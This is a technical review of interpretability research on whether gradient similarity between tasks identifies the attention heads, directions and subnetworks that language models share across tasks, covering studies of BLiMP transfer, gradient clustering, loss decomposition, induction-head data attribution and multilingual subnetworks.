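Gradients taken from part of a network often identify recognisable skills. In one set of experiments, a score computed from a single attention head's weights predicted which texts would speed up that head's formation. But most of this work traces gradients to scattered weights or directions in weight space rather than to components. No published study seems to have tested whether gradient alignment identifies the components that a fine-tuned model reuses.

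### Same weights or same direction?

Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, compared two possible reasons why learning one task helps with another. The tasks might involve the same weights, or training on them might change those weights in the same direction. The tasks in the study came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that covers 67 English constructions. One sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the other differs just enough to break a rule, as in "John did not see anything" and "John did see anything".

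To isolate each construction, Weber and colleagues subtracted the gradient for the ungrammatical sentences from the gradient for the grammatical ones, much as *Under the Influence* does with its scores. They kept only the weights where the difference exceeded 0.001. On average, these made up 5% of the weights and accounted for 81% of the total size of the gradient.

They pretrained models of three sizes on Wikipedia and fine-tuned a separate copy on each construction, using at most 20 steps of plain gradient descent. They then measured how much each copy's accuracy changed on every other construction. The table shows how well three measures predicted this transfer in the largest model (203 million weights). Overlap is the number of weights selected for both tasks divided by the number selected for either.

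| Measure | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|
| Gradient cosine within the shared weights | 0.69 |
| Overlap of the selected weights | 0.39 |
| Cosine multiplied by overlap | 0.46 |

The correlation of 0.69 is far higher than the 0.061 that Jin and Ren found between gradient conflict and forgetting in OLMo-1B. The experiment's design probably explains much of the gap. A model passes a BLiMP pair if its loss is lower on the grammatical sentence, so accuracy depends on the difference between two losses. Weber and colleagues computed the gradient of that same difference, and their fine-tuning runs were short enough that a first-order prediction had a good chance of being accurate.

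Weber and colleagues expected the product to predict transfer best, but it didn't, possibly because overlap measures how many weights the tasks share and not how much of the gradient those weights hold. Suppose each task selects 100 weights and the tasks have 20 in common, so the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. If those 20 weights hold 80% of the squared length of both gradients, the cosine over all the selected weights is 0.8 times the cosine within the shared ones. Multiplying by 0.11 instead of 0.8 makes the tasks look almost unrelated.

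Weber and colleagues used gradients to define the overlap too, so both measures describe where and how training would change the model, not which parts it uses. The weak result for overlap therefore doesn't show that sharing components matters little for transfer.

Results for single constructions illustrate how tasks can share weights and still interfere. Average transfer between the tasks on irregular word forms was −0.97 in the largest model, on a scale where −1 means accuracy fell to zero. These tasks test the same kinds of words in different roles. For example, "hidden" is right in "the hidden cat" but wrong in "she hidden the cat", so a model that learns to prefer "hidden" in both will do better on one task and worse on the other. Tasks on agreement between determiners and nouns ("this cat", "these cats") helped one another (average transfer 0.56). Tasks on binding, which concerns what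 words such as "himself" can refer to, had almost no effect on one another.

Subtracting gradients also reduced the damage from fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the grammatical sentences made the model much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, whereas fine-tuning on the difference between the gradients of paired sentences barely affected those predictions and taught the construction at least as well. This suggests that most of the damage came from what the two sentences in a pair have in common, though changing only 5% of the weights may also have helped.

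Weber and colleagues repeated the analysis at nine checkpoints during pretraining. Overlap grew for all kinds of task pairs, while alignment grew mainly between tasks on the same phenomenon. They conclude that models gradually learn to share structure between related tasks. But both measures would also rise if the gradients got longer, because the paper selected weights with a fixed threshold and measured alignment over time with a dot product.

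BLiMP's sentences come from templates, so the models may have learned some quirks of the templates along with the grammar. The method also requires minimal pairs, which are rare outside linguistics. A developer comparing a form-filling task with pretraining data would first have to write incorrect forms that differ from the correct ones only in the skill of interest.

### Sorting examples by gradient

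Michaud and colleagues developed a method called Quanta Discovery from Gradients, which uses gradients to discover skills that nobody has defined in advance. They reason that if a model uses the same internal module to make two predictions, both gradients should be nonzero and similar within that module and close to zero in irrelevant ones.

1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly. Michaud and colleagues used a Pythia model with 19 million weights, not counting embeddings, and chose tokens with a loss below 0.1, which means a probability above about 0.9.
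2. Compute the gradient for each token, scale it to length 1, and calculate the cosine for every pair.
3. Convert each cosine c to 1 − arccos(c)/π, which is 0 for opposite gradients, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for identical ones.
4. Use spectral clustering to divide the tokens into 400 groups whose members have similar gradients.

The method compares single tokens and ignores the length of their gradients, so it can detect some similarity between predictions the model already gets right, which a comparison of whole texts would probably miss. But it compares how the weights would have to change to make each prediction more confident, which may not match how the model made the prediction.

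Many of the groups made sense, but not all. In most groups, the correct token was always the same. Michaud and colleagues checked these by hand and found that the model usually had a consistent reason to predict that token. But two predictions of the same token can produce similar error signals in every layer, so some of these groups could have formed without any shared head. A group in which the model had to continue a numerical sequence is better evidence of a shared skill, because the correct tokens were different numbers.

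Putting each token in a single group assumes that predicting it takes only one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, as it would if several skills contributed. They also say that the groups don't give a mechanistic understanding of the skills, only examples that others could investigate. The sizes of the groups roughly matched a prediction from their theory of scaling, but this doesn't show which components the model uses to predict the tokens in a group.

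*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) approximates each training example's gradient as a weighted sum of a few "atoms", which are directions in weight space learned from the gradients themselves. This avoids assuming that each example involves only one skill. The gradient of an example that asks for arithmetic in a bulleted list could combine an arithmetic atom with a list atom.

The model was Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions and responses using LoRA matrices with 2.2 million weights. Rosser rescaled the gradients with EK-FAC, compressed each to 6,800 numbers and learned 500 atoms. Rosser judged each atom by its coherence, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that used it most.

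Only five atoms had a coherence above 0.5. They corresponded to short factual questions (0.725), grammar correction, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. Another 38 had a coherence between 0.1 and 0.5. Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures.

The atoms grouped examples by type of task rather than subject, which Rosser takes as a sign of shared computation. But most of the top five atoms also have a characteristic answer format, and Kim and colleagues found that format largely determines gradient similarity. In the data that LESS selected for TyDiQA, a question set with short answers, short answers were 1.9 times as common as in the whole pool. An atom for yes/no questions may therefore represent little more than how to begin an answer with "yes" or "no".

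Besides reading the examples, Rosser added some of the atoms to the fine-tuned weights, or subtracted them, and measured how often the model showed the matching behaviour on 100 questions. The table gives the highest and lowest rates over five strengths in both directions.

| Behaviour | Coherence of atom | Unchanged model | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes or no | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
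| Writing code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Using bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Using numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is strong evidence that this direction controls a behaviour. The falls are less convincing because a large enough change to the weights can disrupt almost any format, and the model became incoherent at the largest changes to the yes/no atom. Comparing the atoms with random directions of the same length would show how specific the falls are.

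Coherence did not predict how well an atom could steer the model. The atom for bulleted lists had one of the lowest coherence values in the table and by far the largest effect. With only five atoms this is weak evidence, but it suggests that strong alignment between examples is a poor guide to how much a behaviour depends on the direction they share. Each atom spans query and value matrices in all 34 layers, so steering with it doesn't show which heads are responsible.

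### Splitting the loss by direction

A skill can develop during training without visibly changing the loss. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to find such skills. The method splits each change in a token's loss into contributions from different directions in weight space.

Suppose the gradient of a token's loss is g and training moves the weights by d. For a direction b of length 1, the first-order contribution to the change in loss is (g · b) × (d · b). The contributions from a full set of perpendicular directions add up to g · d, the first term of the Taylor expansion. POLCA therefore divides a dot product among directions, much as one can divide it among components, and adds a correction for curvature.

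For example, suppose a model has two weights, with g = (−2, 1) and d = (0.1, 0.19). If the directions are the two weights themselves, the first contributes −0.2 and the second +0.19, for a total of −0.01. The loss curve therefore looks almost flat, even though training has substantially changed how the model handles this token.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions of highest curvature at a series of checkpoints, each perpendicular to the earlier ones. They dropped directions along which the average loss rose over training, since these probably reflected back-and-forth movement rather than learning. For each remaining direction, they kept a running total of each token's contributions and grouped tokens whose totals followed similar curves. A token could belong to different groups for different directions.

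POLCA was tested on a model with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each output digit requires a slightly different skill, and some digits also require the model to carry a 1 from the column to the right. The table compares groups based on POLCA with groups based on the ordinary loss and groups based on an older method that splits the loss by individual weight.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a sudden change after the overall loss had levelled off |
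|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Grouping by the ordinary loss identified the digit's position but not whether it involved a carry. About half of all sums involve a carry into any given digit, so 51.4% is close to what random groups would produce. The figure for POLCA is somewhat inflated because the method forms separate groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce a nearly pure one. But one of the first two directions already had a group in which 90% of the tokens involved a carry, which would be hard to explain by chance.

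Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved in the opposite way from the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, so an average over both would partly hide the change. The descriptions are less objective than the labels for carrying, because the researchers refined them by hand after looking at typical examples.

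The addition experiment is good evidence that one number for the whole model can hide a skill that a finer split reveals. But a direction of high curvature isn't a component, because it usually combines weights from many heads and layers, and Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that it may also mix several concepts. One could look for the part of the network that carries the 1 by disabling the heads or neurons whose weights have the largest entries in the direction.

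### Which texts build an attention head?

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, start from a known component and search for the texts that build it. They change the usual influence function in two ways. First, they use only the gradients and curvature of one head's weights. They also replace the loss on a test answer with a probe, f, that measures how well the head does its job. The score for a training text P is

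−(gradient of f)ᵀ × (curvature)⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on P)

with all three terms restricted to the head. The minus sign makes the score positive for texts that help, because f rises as the head improves.

Chen, Luo and Pan probe induction heads with a repeating sequence of random tokens, so that they measure copying and not knowledge of particular words. At each position in a repeat, they measure how much the head's output directly raises the score of the correct next token. For previous-token heads, which induction heads depend on, they measure how much attention the head pays to the token just before the current one.

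They tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. They scored every training sample from the period in which the heads form and selected the most influential, at most 10% of the total. They then either cancelled these samples' gradients or added extra copies of the samples.

Deleting the samples delayed the heads or weakened them during this period, and repeating the samples made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. This held for both kinds of head and all four model sizes.

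The models eventually reached similar head scores whichever samples Chen, Luo and Pan deleted or repeated, so the selected texts affected the speed of learning more than the outcome. The induction score also kept rising when they masked the gradients of 95% of the samples in the window. No small set of texts seems essential for an induction head. The head probably forms because copying lowers the loss on a great many texts, some of which contribute more than others.

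Those stronger texts were highly repetitive, and included XML, LaTeX, lists of database entries and strings of meaningless repeated characters. This makes sense for a head that learns to continue repeated patterns, but someone looking for texts that teach a model to copy names into a form would probably not have thought of them.

To test whether the scores were specific to induction, Chen, Luo and Pan compared the top samples for three induction heads and three other heads in the smallest model. The induction heads shared many influential samples and overlapped clearly less with the other heads. When the researchers deleted or repeated samples chosen for one induction head, the other induction heads changed too. The scores therefore don't just reflect how hard a text is to predict, since hard texts would affect every head.

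A language model described the patterns in the top 2,000 samples and wrote programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this synthetic text to the training data raised the induction scores at the end of the training window.

| Model | Without synthetic text | With patterns found in the 14-million-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million weights | 0.472 | 0.523 |
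| 70 million weights | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million weights | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Patterns found in the largest model itself raised its score only to 0.521. Gradients from a small model therefore seem good enough for finding texts that build this kind of head in a larger one, at least over this range of sizes.

These experiments are the best available support for scores computed from a single component. The researchers computed the scores using only the head's own weights and a direct measure of its function, and did so for the period when the head was forming rather than for the finished model. They then changed the training data, and the head responded as predicted.

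The experiments concern how heads form in pretraining, not how fine-tuning uses them. One could adapt the method by replacing the probe with the loss on a fine-tuning task and keeping the restriction to one head. The score would then show which pretraining texts change the head in a way that helps the task, but it would no longer be guaranteed to measure copying. It would also miss indirect effects, which Chen, Luo and Pan deliberately leave out. For example, a text might help an induction head mainly by improving the previous-token head in an earlier layer.

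### Subnetworks for different languages

Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023), in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, tested whether separating components by language also separates the influence of each language's training data. They used XLM-R, a model trained on text in many languages. If the model processed German and Korean with different attention heads, disabling the heads that German doesn't need should reduce the influence of Korean training data on German predictions.

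They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples in each of five languages. For each language, they repeatedly removed the 10% of heads to which the loss was least sensitive, until performance fell to 95% of its original level. The remaining heads formed that language's subnetwork. They then used TracIn, with cosines in place of dot products, to find the 100 training examples with the most positive influence on each test example, and counted how many came from each language. They did this for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases and classifying product reviews.

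Using a language's own subnetwork usually raised the share of influential examples in that language, but only by 1 to 8 percentage points. For German reviews, the share of German examples rose from 33% to 35%, while the share of English examples rose from 17% to 24%. Removing the heads that weren't needed for German therefore made German predictions depend more on English, a closely related language. Choenni and colleagues also tried random subnetworks of the same size for German on the paraphrase task. These didn't raise the share of German examples, so the selected heads did have some connection to the language.

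They next restricted fine-tuning so that examples in each language could change only that language's subnetwork. People often use this technique to keep languages from interfering with one another. It raised average accuracy on paraphrases from 74.8% to 78.4%, but the gain did not come from isolating the languages. Influence from the same language fell for Korean on the paraphrase task and for Chinese, French and Spanish on reviews. Across checkpoints, subnetworks that relied more on their own language tended to be less accurate.

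Random subnetworks gave the opposite result. After training with them, English predictions drew 97% of their positive influence from English examples, but average accuracy was only about 56%. Choenni and colleagues suggest that a random set of heads has to learn the language and the task from scratch, so it uses the most direct examples first. Their earlier paper, *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks* (2022), also suggests that the benefit comes from interaction between subnetworks. Its results were best when every language used a subnetwork, and worse when the researchers left out a single language.

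Languages whose subnetworks shared more attention heads had more positive influence on each other, but overlap was not strongly correlated with negative influence. Overlap is therefore a better guide to where gradients will align than to where they will conflict. The comparison is a limited test of components because the masks covered only attention heads. Two languages with no heads in common would still share MLP layers and embeddings, where their gradients could align.

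### Comparisons with causal tests

None of these experiments measures gradient alignment between two tasks and then disables the aligned components before and after fine-tuning. The closest study, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026), compared shared components with damage from fine-tuning but didn't measure the alignment of weight gradients between tasks.

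They used edge attribution patching, which estimates how important each connection between two components is. They removed the crucial information from an input, for instance by masking the words that reveal a reviewer's opinion, and recorded how much the signal along each connection changed. They then multiplied this change by the gradient of the model's output score with respect to the signal. A connection that carries no signal scores zero, even if the model could easily be trained to use it. The method therefore measures current use better than a gradient with respect to weights does.

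The result is still an estimate, so it was checked by replacing the signals themselves. Replacing them for the 400 highest-scoring connections reduced performance by 79 to 86% across four models and three tasks, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections.

For pairs of very different tasks, such as classifying reviews and translating into French, fine-tuning on one task did more damage to the other when the two shared more of their important connections. When Li, Sen and colleagues froze the shared components during fine-tuning, the model recovered part of the lost performance. This intervention provides evidence that changes to shared components contribute to forgetting.

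The correlation itself is less convincing. The table averages the results for Llama 3.2 1B over the four dissimilar datasets on which each fine-tuned model was tested.

| Fine-tuned on | Average overlap of important connections | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 31% | 86% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 28% | 76% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 30% | 7% |
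| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 24% | 7% |

The overlaps are similar, but the drops differ by a factor of ten. Training on reviews was destructive, unlike training on questions, perhaps because a model that learns to answer with a single label can no longer translate. Similarly, forgetting in OLMo-1B depended more on the separate effects of the fine-tuning task and the old text than on how the two were related.

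Overlap also can't predict whether fine-tuning will help or harm. In the same model, Yelp and SST-2 shared 40% of their important connections, and training on Yelp improved performance on SST-2 by 52%. SST-2 and Tatoeba, a set of translations, shared 34%, and training on SST-2 reduced performance on Tatoeba by 99%. Gradient similarity can be positive or negative, so its sign could distinguish these cases.

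Li, Sen and colleagues also checked whether the important attention heads included induction heads. The overlap was largest for GPT-2 Small on CoQA, and they suggest that finding an answer in a passage resembles the pattern matching that induction heads do. Their figures imply that 19 of the 24 induction heads were among the 109 important heads. This is little or no evidence that the task relies on induction heads in particular, because a random choice of 109 of the model's 144 heads would include about 18 of the 24.

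Two tasks seem to share much more of a model when the components being compared are large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits for different tasks in several language models, measuring overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. When the components were whole heads and MLP layers, the overlap between any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models was between 0.62 and 1 under one method of finding circuits. When they were single neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19 in any model, except between two closely related sets of science questions. The cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients for a whole MLP layer could therefore be high even if the tasks use different neurons within it.

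Some studies of small models include causal tests at more than one stage of training. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports an experiment on a model that learned addition and subtraction with the digits reversed. At four checkpoints, the researchers disabled each of the model's 36 attention heads in turn and recorded how much accuracy fell on each task. They used the difference between the two patterns to measure how much the tasks share, and compared it with how well the ability to handle longer numbers transferred from one task to the other.

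*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) examines small models before and after fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained the models to copy either the first or the last item of a sequence, then fine-tuned them to refuse one of the two tasks. They replaced internal signals at both stages to find which parts mattered. After balanced pretraining, a single channel in the second layer was enough to restore either kind of copying. After unbalanced pretraining, the two tasks relied more on different parts. The researchers attribute unwanted refusals of the other task to shared components, because refusals spread more in models whose tasks were less separate. Computing the gradient cosine for each channel before fine-tuning would show whether it predicts which models refuse too much.
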